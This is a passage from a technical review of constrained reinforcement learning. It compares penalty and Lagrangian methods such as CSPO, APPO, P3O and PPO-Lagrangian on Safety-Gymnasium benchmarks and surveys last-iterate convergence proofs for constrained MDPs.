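| Swimmer | 4.4 (20) | 5.2 (25) | 8.7 (28) | 12.8 (116) |

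CSPO recovered fastest in six tasks and APPO in the other three. Both were much faster than PPO-Lagrangian in most tasks, which is stronger evidence of damping than the original APPO curves. If a policy's true cost were exactly at the limit, independent sampling noise would push its measured cost over the limit in half of all epochs, and each violation would last two epochs on average. Several of CSPO's and APPO's recovery times are not far above two epochs.

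APPO's violations were shorter than PPO-Lagrangian's but not consistently rarer. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO in every task, partly because it kept a larger safety margin. In Hopper, for example, CSPO's final cost was 7.

The methods differ less clearly in reward preservation. CSPO's ratio was between 0.96 and 1.01 in eight tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian's ratio also stayed close to 1 in six tasks. In the car's button task, where returns are close to zero, and in Swimmer, the ratio varied too much between seeds to be informative.

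CSPO took longer to recover from violations where the cost was steep. Belouadah and colleagues compared the flattest 30% of violations with the steepest 30%. Time to safety rose from 3.6 to 5.3 epochs for Ant, from 2.3 to 6.2 for Humanoid and from 4.2 to 7.5 for HalfCheetah. They attribute the slower recovery to deliberately careful steps that preserve reward, but reward preservation was slightly lower in the steep group for all three robots, for example 0.99 against 1.02 for Ant.

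The slowdown does not follow from the derivation either, because dividing by ‖∇g‖² should make each step remove the same fraction of the excess, however steep the cost is. The slowdown may occur because violations are larger where the cost is steep, or because a stronger reward gradient opposes the correction there.

### Choosing the strength of the correction

Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the five running and swimming tasks and to 0.3 for the four navigation tasks. They reason that running robots can break a speed limit suddenly and by a wide margin, while violations in navigation build up gradually. In the Point robot's goal task, a larger α restored safety faster but temporarily lowered the reward. The penalty weights they list for APPO, P3O and IPO are the same for all nine tasks, so CSPO had an advantage in tuning.

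They also propose a schedule that requires no choice for each task:

α = min(1, max(0, J_C − d)/d),

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator. With a limit of 25, α is 0.4 at a cost of 35 and reaches 1 at a cost of 50. The schedule controlled cost about as well as the fixed values in eight tasks but did not consistently improve the reward. It has a weakness near the limit, where α itself goes to zero. The correction then grows with the square of the excess and provides almost no damping for small oscillations.

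The multiplier's settings mattered less than in PPO-Lagrangian. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 gave similar results, but 0.1 made the policy too cautious and left part of the cost budget unused. Changing the multiplier's learning rate mainly affected early training.

Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the best α still depends on the task and that CSPO needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to obtain when costs are rare or change abruptly. Noise also biases w, because random errors increase the average squared length of an estimated gradient. This makes the cost look steeper than it is, so the correction becomes too weak. The effect is largest where the true gradient is small, which is where CSPO is supposed to make the strongest correction.

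## Penalty methods and standard algorithms tested in the same code

P2BPO, APPO, FCPO and CSPO each outperformed the algorithms they were compared with in tests run by their own developers. Comparing the published scores across papers would not show which is best, because the same algorithm can score very differently from one paper to the next.

### Why published scores cannot be pooled

In Dey and colleagues' tests, P2BPO reached a return of 15 in the car's goal task and PPO-Lagrangian reached 14. Belouadah and colleagues measured 27.7 for PPO-Lagrangian in a task with the same name and cost limit. P2BPO did slightly better when the same team ran both methods, but comparing its return with Belouadah and colleagues' figure would make PPO-Lagrangian look almost twice as good. Dey and colleagues used three seeds, trained for 15 million steps and tested the finished policies, while Belouadah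 and colleagues used five seeds, trained for 10 million steps and averaged over the last fifth of training.

Cost limits also differ. Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 50 for their circling ant, and P3O reached a return of 254. Wizwand's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning on AntCircle*, a page on a site that collects published scores, lists P3O at 183 with a limit of 10. An agent can earn less reward under a stricter limit, so the lower score does not mean the second P3O agent was worse.

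An algorithm's score can depend on the software that implements it, even without a safety constraint. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* compares three libraries' versions of ordinary PPO. They scored 4,296, 2,607 and 1,781 on the running ant, and 113, 38 and 274 on the swimming robot, so their ranking also changed. Many of the gaps between safe algorithms are smaller than these differences. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives such differences in experimental set-up as a reason to test safe algorithms on a common platform.

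The abbreviation PCPO can also be confusing. Projection-based CPO shares it with the proactive method of Yang and colleagues, and OmniSafe's list of algorithms expands it to "Proximal Constrained Policy Optimization".

### Twelve algorithms on nine tasks

Belouadah and colleagues ran the broadest recent test on shared code when they introduced CSPO. They trained twelve algorithms in the OmniSafe library on the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks from their recovery tests, with a cost limit of 25. Each run had 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, so each epoch held 20 full-length episodes. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, a quarter of the width that Ray and colleagues used in 2019.

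Besides CPO, the test included four algorithms that are neither penalty methods nor ordinary Lagrangian ones:

- FOCOPS, also a baseline in the P3O experiments, trains the network to imitate an ideal updated policy.
- Projection-based CPO takes a trust-region step for reward alone, then moves to the nearest policy that meets a linear estimate of the cost limit.
- CUP also improves the reward first and projects afterwards, but it uses ordinary gradient steps instead of CPO's matrix calculations.
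- C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.

The scores are interquartile means (the average of the middle half of the values) over the last 100 epochs. Each cell below gives return / cost.

| Algorithm | Point Goal | Point Button | Car Goal | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 / 23.7 | 10.2 / 24.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| APPO | 23.1 / 24.3 | 9.0 / 25.2 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 2,961 / 24.5 | 1,230 / 23.6 |
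| IPO | 23.4 / 27.5 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 186 / 27.1 |
| EPO | 20.2 / 24.6 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 2,755 / 13.9 | 1,340 / 12.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 21.8 / 22.0 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 |
| PID Lagrangian | 6.4 / 25.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 |
| CPO | 22.6 / 26.9 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 |

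P3O reached a return of 1,255 at a cost of 24.4 in Hopper, close to APPO's result.

IPO exceeded the limit in eight of the nine tasks, with costs as high as 34.7 in the car's button task. Its good returns in the goal tasks therefore come partly from violating the constraint. A log barrier should keep the policy below the limit. IPO probably failed to do so because OmniSafe's version applies a constant weight once the cost exceeds the limit. If that constant is only slightly larger than the optimal Lagrange multiplier, most batches have to exceed the limit for the average weight to reach the multiplier, so the policy settles above the limit.

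EPO, by contrast, often kept costs further below the limit than necessary. It exceeded the limit in only one of the nine tasks, by 0.2, and its costs in the five running and swimming tasks were only 11 to 19. Its return was 15% lower than CSPO's in Ant and the Point robot's goal task, and 37% lower in the button task. This fits the earlier calculation that EPO's smoothed penalty can make the policy settle well inside the feasible region.

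PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest of the learned penalties, remains competitive. It met the cost limit in five tasks and exceeded it by less than 2 in three others. In the car's goal task it had the highest return, 27.7, but its cost was 26.8 ± 2.0. Belouadah and colleagues count any average cost above 25 as a failure, so they rank CSPO first in that task with a return of 27.1. PPO-Lagrangian's cost interval includes 25, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse the result. PPO-Lagrangian performed poorly in Hopper, with a return of 607 ± 475.

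CSPO stayed within the cost limit in all nine tasks. In the four navigation tasks and in Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, it had the highest return of the algorithms that met the limit. In HalfCheetah, its return was 2,008 ± 416. FOCOPS, PID Lagrangian, C-TRPO and EPO all had higher returns within the limit, with FOCOPS reaching 2,871 at a cost of 20. In Swimmer, CSPO's return of 91 ± 56 is too uncertain to rank.

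Belouadah and colleagues, who developed CSPO, ran this test themselves, and some of their summaries overstate its advantage. They report an average gain in return of 15.6%. Their conference poster compares CSPO with the best baseline in six tasks, and in five of them the gains average about 6%. In the sixth, the car's button task, the gain is 133%, but CSPO's return is only 0.7 and the baseline's is 0.3. Unconstrained PPO reaches 17.5 in OmniSafe's benchmark, so neither agent had learned much of the task. For Hopper, the poster gives the best baseline return as 1,559, although in the paper PID Lagrangian and C-TRPO scored 1,579 and 1,597 within the limit.

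Belouadah and colleagues also argue that CSPO's lead over APPO and PPO-Lagrangian isolates the benefit of scaling the correction by the steepness of the cost. However, APPO also differs from CSPO because its quadratic term acts below the limit as well as above it, and its penalty coefficient was set separately. Running CSPO with a constant w, tuned as carefully as α, would be a cleaner test.

### OmniSafe's own benchmark

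OmniSafe's developers published their own results for the same suite, limit and training length. They had less at stake in the ranking, although some of them also developed CUP. Their benchmark omits IPO, EPO, APPO and CSPO but includes P3O on every task. Each cell again gives return / cost, but for policies tested after training. The navigation tasks are the level-1 versions, which Belouadah and colleagues' scores suggest they used too.

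| Algorithm | Point Goal | Point Button | Car Goal | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1.6 / 31.1 | −0.3 / 52.9 | −1.1 / 50.6 | 2,637 / 20.7 | 1,232 / 16.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 / 25.8 | 4.6 / 20.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | 3,262 / 12.1 | 962 / 14.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.5 / 23.0 | 6.9 / 31.2 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 3,042 / 19.5 | 1,392 / 11.2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 8.4 / 25.7 | 1.2 / 29.4 | 10.6 / 30.7 | 3,213 / 14.3 | 1,713 / 9.0 |
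| CPO | 20.5 / 28.8 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 1,714 / 13.4 |
| Projection-based CPO | 18.6 / 23.0 | 2.7 / 49.4 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 2,257 / 10.4 | 1,551 / 15.5 |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 / 33.7 | 5.9 / 38.2 | 15.2 / 31.7 | 3,184 / 14.8 | 1,438 / 10.1 |
| CUP | 14.4 / 19.0 | 3.5 / 39.6 | 6.1 / 36.1 | 3,216 / 18.3 | 1,716 / 7.5 |

The two tests agree on several points. CPO earned high returns in the goal tasks but exceeded the limit, as it did in 2019. PID Lagrangian did well on the running robots and badly in navigation. PPO-Lagrangian was unreliable in Hopper, where its return varied by ±753 in OmniSafe's test. Projection-based CPO had a low return in Ant (1,729 in the CSPO paper). FOCOPS did well in HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,965.

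Other rankings differ between the CSPO paper and OmniSafe's test. In the car's goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was slightly higher than CPO's in the CSPO paper but only about half of CPO's in OmniSafe's test. In HalfCheetah, its return was 36% below FOCOPS's in the CSPO paper and almost equal to it in OmniSafe's test. CUP's policy for the ant met the cost limit comfortably in OmniSafe's test, but in the CSPO paper its cost was 26.6 and its return was lower.

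Exploration noise may explain part of the difference. It affects costs measured during training, as in the CSPO paper, but not the costs of a finished policy tested without noise. Without noise, a robot that holds its speed just under the limit no longer exceeds it by accident. This would explain why PPO-Lagrangian's cost in HalfCheetah was 24.6 during the last epochs of training in the CSPO paper but 3.4 after training in OmniSafe's test. It does not explain why several costs in the navigation tasks were higher in OmniSafe's test.

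The navigation costs are also very uncertain. PPO-Lagrangian's cost in the Point robot's goal task had a standard deviation of 35. If the average comes from ten test episodes, as in OmniSafe's comparison of the three libraries, its standard error is about 11, so an average cost of 25.8 is almost no evidence of whether the policy meets a limit of 25.

OmniSafe's benchmark also shows that a poor score for PID Lagrangian does not necessarily come from the PID rule. Both tables pair the rule with PPO. When OmniSafe's benchmark paired it with TRPO instead, the return rose from 8.4 to 19.2 in the Point robot's goal task and from 10.6 to 25.5 in the car's. The ordinary multiplier improved similarly with TRPO. In navigation, the choice of policy update made at least as much difference as the choice of multiplier rule, but the CSPO paper's results include neither TRPO version.

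One of OmniSafe's baselines ends the episode as soon as the cost reaches the limit, instead of applying a penalty, so the agent loses whatever reward it could have earned in the remaining steps. Combined with PPO, this early termination reached a return of 4.5 in the car's button task, where none of the algorithms in the table above scored more than 1.5. In the harder version of the car's goal task it reached 6.6, against at most 3.7 for those algorithms. The comparison is not quite fair, because the test episodes seem to have ended at the limit too. The average cost was exactly 25 in both tasks, with no variation. An agent trained this way needs the same cut-off when deployed, and not every robot can stop mid-task. Even so, the result suggests that the penalty methods miss a lot of the available reward in the hardest tasks.

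### Where P3O's rank depends on the task

P3O earned almost no reward in OmniSafe's navigation tasks, as in Sun and colleagues' goal tasks, but it has ranked near the top in tasks with simulated ants. Wizwand's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning on AntReach* lists eight algorithms under a cost limit of 25, and P3O has the highest return of those that met the limit (73.6, against 61.5 for APPO and 54.2 for PPO-Lagrangian). In the circle task, which has a limit of 10, P3O is second. CPO has the highest return of all on AntReach, but its cost of 35 exceeds the limit, and it has the lowest return in the circle task.

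These lists are weak evidence because they give averages without any measure of spread. They probably come from experiments with e-COP, the algorithm that ranks first in the circle task. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) designed e-COP for episodes of fixed length, where the best action can depend on how much time is left, so it learns a separate policy for each time step. Its objective combines P3O's penalty with an augmented Lagrangian like APPO's, which is meant to soften the jump at the limit.

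Noise in episode costs may explain P3O's uneven record, because a large κ makes the policy settle below the limit by a margin that grows with the noise. When episode costs vary little, the policy can stay close to the limit. In navigation, a single bad layout can cause hundreds of unsafe steps, so the policy has to stay much further below the limit, and the robot may hardly move.

A robot that stays where it is is not necessarily safe. P3O's cost in the car's goal task was 50.6, with a standard deviation of 99. A policy with zero cost in four out of five episodes and a cost of about 245 in the fifth would have nearly the same mean and standard deviation. A stationary car would produce this pattern if it sometimes stopped in a hazard.

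### What a final score leaves out

FOCOPS clearly beat CSPO in HalfCheetah but was much less safe during training. By the CSPO paper's recovery measures, FOCOPS apparently spent about 117 epochs over the limit, compared with 40 for CSPO, and took an average of 36 epochs (roughly 700,000 steps) to get back under it, compared with 8 epochs for CSPO. FOCOPS was also slow to recover in navigation, taking 21 epochs in the Point robot's goal task and 40 in the car's. These results support Agnihotri and colleagues, who single out FOCOPS as an algorithm that oscillates.

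An average over seeds can poorly predict the result of training a single policy. In the Point robot's goal task, CUP averaged 98 violations per run, with a standard deviation of 109. Since the count cannot be negative, some runs must have had very few violations and others far more than 98.

The interquartile mean has its own drawback when applied to cost. It keeps one extreme run from distorting a comparison of returns, but the cost limit applies to the ordinary average, which includes extreme runs. For costs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 80, the average is 30 and the interquartile mean is 20, so a method with occasional high-cost failures can appear to meet a limit of 25 when it does not. Costs are often skewed in this direction because they cannot fall below zero but can rise to 1,000 in an episode.

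OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the distribution of all episode costs throughout training, over 10 million steps, with five seeds and four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian oscillated widely and had the most extreme violations, and a PID multiplier markedly reduced the extremes. P3O oscillated less than PPO-Lagrangian and spent less of its training over the cost limit, for slightly less reward. These results are more favourable to P3O than its final navigation costs. But the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may be missing the worst episodes, which matter most for safety.

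## What has been proved about convergence

A training curve from a few runs on one task cannot establish that a method will converge on other tasks, but a proof can if its assumptions hold. For problems with finitely many states, researchers have proved last-iterate convergence for a quadratic penalty, the augmented Lagrangian and primal-dual methods with extra regularisation. None of these proofs covers the neural policies that researchers train on Safety Gym.

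### A linear program behind a nonconvex problem

In most CMDPs, expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities. Suppose an agent walks from one room to another with probability p and, once there, takes an action that earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Its expected reward is pq, which is 1 when p = q = 1 and 0 when p = q = 0. The policy halfway between these gets ¼, but if expected reward were concave it would get at least ½. The gradient is also zero at p = q = 0, so gradient ascent that starts there would never leave the worst policy.

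The problem becomes much simpler when one describes a policy by how often it visits each state and action. The state-action occupancy measure

μ(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Both scores are linear in it:

J_R = Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) and J_C = Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a).

Averaging the occupancy measures of the two agents above gives an agent that enters the second room half the time and always takes the rewarded action there. Ignoring discounting, its reward is ½.

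The discounted visits to each state must also equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states. These conditions are linear too, so a CMDP with finitely many states can be written as a linear program. Its solution μ gives the policy π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_a′ μ(s,a′).

Linear programs have no duality gap. Let D(λ) be the highest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies. For a feasible policy, this expression is at least J_R, so D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward. The duality gap is the difference between the minimum of D(λ) over λ and the best feasible reward. In the two-action example, D(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.75λ and 0.25λ. Its minimum is 0.25, at λ = 1, and the best feasible reward is also 0.25, so the gap is zero.

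Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for a general class of policies and approximately zero for sufficiently rich parametrisations. The agent without memory, whose reward is p² and whose cost is p, shows why the policy class matters. D(λ) is the same as before, but the best feasible reward is only 0.0625, so the gap is 0.1875.

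The gap can also return when the transition probabilities are uncertain and a policy has to do well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears only if the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value. Such problems arise when a robot trained in a simulator must stay within its cost limit despite differences between the simulator and the real world.

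Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude from the zero gap that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than unconstrained reinforcement learning, apart from the relatively simple search for the right multipliers. But the right multiplier does not identify the right policy, as the two-action example showed. Paternain and colleagues caution that a zero gap does not mean one can always solve the problem.

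### Guarantees for a mixture of policies

Early proofs for primal-dual methods avoid this difficulty by bounding the average reward and cost of all the policies from a training run. In 2020, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues analysed one such method, which uses the natural policy gradient. This gradient measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change. According to Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the guarantee is that the average reward is at most ε below the optimum and the average cost is at most ε over the limit.

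The cost half of this guarantee follows almost directly from the multiplier rule. Each update raises λ by at least η times the current excess cost, so after T updates

average excess ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero, regardless of how the individual policies vary. In the earlier run where p jumps between 0 and 1, λ never exceeds 1.08 and η is 0.12, so the average excess after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.009.

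The average violation is small because the three safe rounds in each cycle offset the unsafe one. Without this offset, the average would be 0.1875 and would not shrink with more training.

Using the guarantee requires storing every policy and drawing one at random for each episode. Lu and colleagues object that this takes too much memory and that any single draw may be very unsafe. Memory is a minor problem for Safety Gym, because a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has roughly 10,000 parameters, and 500 such networks fit into about 20 megabytes. The safety objection is stronger. A random draw meets a limit on expected cost, but a user who keeps only the last network may have kept the one with p = 1.

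In a finite problem, one can turn the mixture into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not achieve this, but a new network could learn to imitate the actions of all the stored ones, since the action frequencies in the pooled and suitably discounted data match those of the averaged occupancy measure. The new network's imitation errors would affect the cost, and the original theorem does not bound these errors.

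### Regularisation and the last policy

The best response to a multiplier jumps because the Lagrangian has no unique maximum at the solution. Adding a small bonus for randomness, τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, makes the maximum unique. In the two-action example, the best response becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as λ passes 1. With τ = 0.1, p equals 0.25 at λ = 1.11. With the same η of 0.12 that produced the endless cycle, each update near this point now removes about 22% of the remaining error in λ, and the policy converges to p = 0.25. If τ is below about 0.011, the best response is so steep that the same η makes the oscillation return.

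Many methods also regularise the multiplier by shrinking it slightly at each update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ηξ)λ + η(J_C − d)).

This speeds up convergence but leaves a constraint violation of ξλ. For ξ = 0.01, the example settles at p = 0.261. The final policy can therefore be proved to be within ε of the solution only when τ and ξ are small, which slows training.

Ying and colleagues proved a result of this type in 2022 for a method that adapts the policy almost fully before each multiplier update. Dongsheng Ding and colleagues proved one in 2023 for a method that alternates between policy and multiplier updates. Müller and colleagues published further results in 2024, as did Montenegro and colleagues. The table uses the comparison in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

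| Result | Gradient evaluations | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, 2022 | 1/ε² | finite states, accurate inner loop, every state a possible start |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | finite states, one constraint, restricted action probabilities |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | 1/ε¹⁰ | finite states, episodes of fixed length |
| Montenegro and colleagues, 2024 | 1/ε⁶ | a non-degeneracy condition on the policy class |

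Halving the error ε takes 4 times as many evaluations at a rate of 1/ε², 64 times as many at 1/ε⁶ and 1,024 times as many at 1/ε¹⁰. Some methods have much faster theoretical rates. An "optimistic" version of Ding and colleagues' method needs only about ln(1/ε) evaluations, but the constants in the bound may be arbitrarily large. Montenegro and colleagues' result requires a condition that fails for log-linear policies (softmax policies whose scores are linear in fixed features).

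### A quadratic penalty without a multiplier

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He prove last-iterate convergence for a plain quadratic penalty in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method addresses exploration without a reward. The agent should visit states and actions as evenly as possible, which means maximising the entropy H of its occupancy measure (normalised to sum to 1), while an excess cost F stays at or below zero. The method maximises

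H − β max(0, F)²

with a single loop of gradient steps and a constant β.

Entropy is not a sum of rewards over steps, so the usual policy gradient does not apply directly. Wolf and colleagues estimate the occupancy measure from a batch of episodes and differentiate the objective with respect to each entry. The derivative is a pseudo-reward for that state and action. Rarely visited pairs get a high pseudo-reward, and the penalty subtracts 2β max(0, F) times each pair's cost. A REINFORCE step on the same batch then updates the policy. Using the same batch twice biases the gradient, but they prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

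The convergence proof relies on hidden convexity, meaning that the penalised problem is convex in the occupancy measure, although not in the policy's parameters. Because of this convexity, moving the occupancy measure a fraction α of the way towards that of the optimal policy removes at least a fraction α of the gap to the optimum. If a small shift in the occupancy measure requires only a small change in the parameters, a gradient step does nearly as well. The gap then shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the step size and the noise.

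For any fixed β, the method solves the penalised problem. To get within ε of the constrained optimum in both entropy and cost, Wolf and colleagues choose

β = (λ* + 1)(λ* + √(λ*² + 2)) / ε,

where λ* is the optimal multiplier. The number of updates is then of order 1/ε² and the batch size of order 1/ε⁴, for a total of about 1/ε⁶ episodes. The proof assumes a zero duality gap but does not need a strictly feasible policy.

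The formula for β is conservative. In the two-action example, where λ* = 1, it gives β = 546 for ε = 0.01, which would leave p only 0.0009 over the limit. A β of 50 would be enough to keep the violation to 0.01. The number of episodes is a bigger obstacle. Safety Gym's limit allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of steps, so an error of a tenth of the limit corresponds to ε = 0.0025. Then 1/ε⁶ is about 4 × 10¹⁵ episodes, compared with 10,000 in a typical training run. This comparison is rough because it ignores constants, and Wolf and colleagues expect the bound to be too pessimistic.

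The paper's main theorem and experiments concern entropy, but the argument should extend to ordinary CMDPs, which maximize expected reward. Expected reward is a simpler objective than entropy because it is linear in the occupancy measure. The main steps of the proof use only convexity and smoothness, and an appendix treats general convex objectives.

The rate for reward would probably be worse. The bound contains a constant for how far the parameters must move to produce a given change in visits, and this constant grows as action probabilities approach 0 or 1. High-entropy policies tend to avoid those extremes, but reward-maximising policies are deterministic in most states. One appendix covers nearly deterministic policies by widening the parameter range as ε shrinks, but its reported rate of 1/ε⁶ treats the constant as fixed. Substituting the paper's own bound for the constant gives about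 1/ε¹⁴ instead.

The experiments measure last-iterate stability more directly than most work on Safety Gym. Wolf and colleagues saved policies throughout late training and counted how many met the constraint within a tolerance. They compared their method with a tuned primal-dual method in a small grid world with four holes (ten seeds) and on a cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving a central zone (five seeds).

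| Share of late policies | Policy Gradient Penalty | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, violation at most 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Grid world, violation at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart, violation at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Cart, violation at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Cart, pole up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

The penalised agent also kept the pole up more often, so its steadier cost did not come from inactivity. In the grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 hardly changed the final entropy but increased the time to convergence from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs. Batches of eight episodes were enough. The useful range of β depends on the units of cost. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the cost of falling into a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β for similar results. The grid world is also an easy test of the penalty, because the safe agent's entropy was only slightly below that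 of an unconstrained one. The optimal multiplier is then small, and so is the constraint violation that remains under a quadratic penalty.

### The augmented Lagrangian for CMDPs

Lu and colleagues apply the classical augmented Lagrangian, the method behind APPO, to CMDPs with ordinary rewards. In outer step t, the method holds the multiplier fixed and improves the policy until its augmented value is within about 1/t² of the best possible. It then updates the multiplier according to the remaining violation. They prove that the last policy is within ε of the optimum in reward and cost after about 1/ε² outer steps.

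The proof rewrites the problem in terms of occupancy measures, which make the augmented Lagrangian concave, and then applies a standard result from constrained optimisation. The policy update uses a pseudo-reward, equal to the ordinary reward minus the augmented penalty weight times the cost, and does not compute an occupancy measure. The pseudo-reward changes whenever the policy's total cost changes.

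Lu and colleagues solve each inner problem with projected Q-ascent, which adds a multiple of each action's predicted future pseudo-reward to that action's probability, then projects the results back onto valid probabilities. The error falls in proportion to one over the number of inner steps, so outer step t needs about t² of them. Over T outer steps, this adds up to about T³ inner steps, so with T = 1/ε² the method needs about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

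Lu and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian method in a cliff world with 21 states and four actions. The agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and may fall off the cliff at most 0.17 times per episode on average, after discounting. The 2020 primal-dual method oscillated, whereas the augmented Lagrangian converged smoothly to the best policy. Two regularised methods, including Ding and colleagues' from 2023, also converged smoothly to it. Müller and colleagues' method did not reach the optimum, and an optimistic method called ReLOAD oscillated rapidly before it converged. The augmented Lagrangian used 10 outer steps of 100 inner steps each, with settings selected to meet the constraint to within 0.001. The 1/ε⁶ bound would give 10¹⁸ evaluations at that tolerance, so it is a poor guide to the speed seen in practice.

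In a version with log-linear policies and 60 features, the augmented Lagrangian again converged reliably. PPO-Lagrangian performed about as well, although it has no such convergence guarantee, and the regularised method did poorly despite having a comparable one.

For Safety-Gymnasium, Lu and colleagues replaced projected Q-ascent with PPO or softmax policy mirror ascent (SPMA), another policy gradient method. They trained on three speed-limit tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds. Each cell gives the final policy's return / cost.

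| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian with SPMA | 3,202 / 22.3 | 2,933 / 24.3 | 1,687 / 18.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian with PPO | 3,043 / 27.4 | 2,934 / 17.9 | 1,644 / 15.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 / 20.0 | 3,010 / 17.3 | 1,675 / 18.4 |
| CPO | 3,011 / 13.7 | 2,686 / 31.2 | 1,683 / 28.9 |

The results support Lu and colleagues' claim of comparable performance. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return in two tasks and stayed within the limit in all three, so the augmented Lagrangian showed no advantage in the final scores. They also report that the SPMA version oscillated least, but this is weaker evidence than it would be in navigation, where costs fluctuate much more.

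PPO-Lagrangian's return in Hopper was 1,675 ± 43 when Lu and colleagues searched over its step sizes and clipping range, compared with 607 ± 475 in the CSPO experiments. Tuning therefore probably explains at least part of its earlier failure there.

The versions run on the robots also differ from the one in the theorem. They make 10 policy updates between multiplier updates, without checking how accurately these solve the inner problem, and each update uses 2,000 steps of data, which is two full episodes.

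### From dual descent to one policy step per update

In October 2026, the same four researchers published *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, which starts from dual descent, the approach Ying and colleagues took in 2022. Dual descent treats the multiplier as the main variable. With an entropy bonus, D(λ) is differentiable, and its slope is the cost limit minus the cost of the best response to λ. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore find the right multiplier if each step computes the best response accurately.

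Lu and colleagues prove that this works even if the agent starts in only a few of the states, which earlier analyses of dual descent had excluded. They then show that the best response does not have to be accurate. If the multiplier moves slowly, its best response does too, and a single natural gradient step from the previous policy keeps up with it. Dual descent then becomes a primal-dual method with one policy step per multiplier update. More policy steps improve the bound:

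| Policy steps per multiplier update | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε⁵ |
| 1, starting near the first best response | 1/ε^3.5 |
| 2, starting near the first best response | 1/ε^2.75 |
| 3, starting near the first best response | 1/ε^2.375 |
| about ln(1/ε) | 1/ε² |

The rates are better from a good start because each natural gradient step roughly squares the error when the policy is near its target. This error is the largest difference in log-probability from the target for any action in any state. At γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the error is below about 0.01, so every action's probability has to be within about 1% of its target value.

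After the loop ends, the method trains a fresh policy for the final multiplier and returns that policy instead of the last one from the loop. This extra training takes about ln(1/ε) steps and is possible because the entropy bonus gives each multiplier exactly one best policy.

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on a constrained bandit with two actions, much like the two-action example. The 2020 primal-dual method oscillated, while the new method converged to the best feasible policy. They then compared the new method with tuned last-iterate methods, including their own augmented Lagrangian, and it converged fastest and did not oscillate. They also extended the 1/ε^3.5 result to log-linear policies, but they have not yet tested the method on large control tasks.

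### Staying feasible throughout training

All of these guarantees concern the end of training. Safe gradient flow, a technique from control theory and constrained optimisation, aims to keep every intermediate policy feasible as well. At each moment it moves the parameters in the direction v that is closest to the reward gradient among those that satisfy

∇J_C · v ≤ α(d − J_C).

The cost may rise at a rate of at most α times the remaining budget, and if it is over the limit, it must fall at a rate of at least α times the excess. With exact gradients and continuous-time updates, a feasible policy therefore stays feasible, and any initial violation decays at least as fast as e^(−αt).

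The solution has the same form as the penalty methods, v = ∇J_R − w∇J_C, with the weight

w = max(0, (∇J_R · ∇J_C − α(d − J_C)) / ‖∇J_C‖²).

In the two-action example, p approaches 0.25 from either side without crossing it, and w approaches the correct multiplier of 1. Nothing accumulates over time, so there is no multiplier to oscillate. CPO applies a similar condition but lets each update use the whole remaining budget.

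Actual training uses finite steps and noisy estimates. If a batch underestimates the cost, the next step can push the policy over the limit, so the guarantee can hold only with high probability, and only if each update uses enough episodes. Safe gradient flow also stops wherever the weighted gradients cancel, and that point may be only a local optimum. Its strength is safety during training, whereas the proofs based on occupancy measures show that the final policy is close to the best one.

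### Which assumptions fail on Safety Gym

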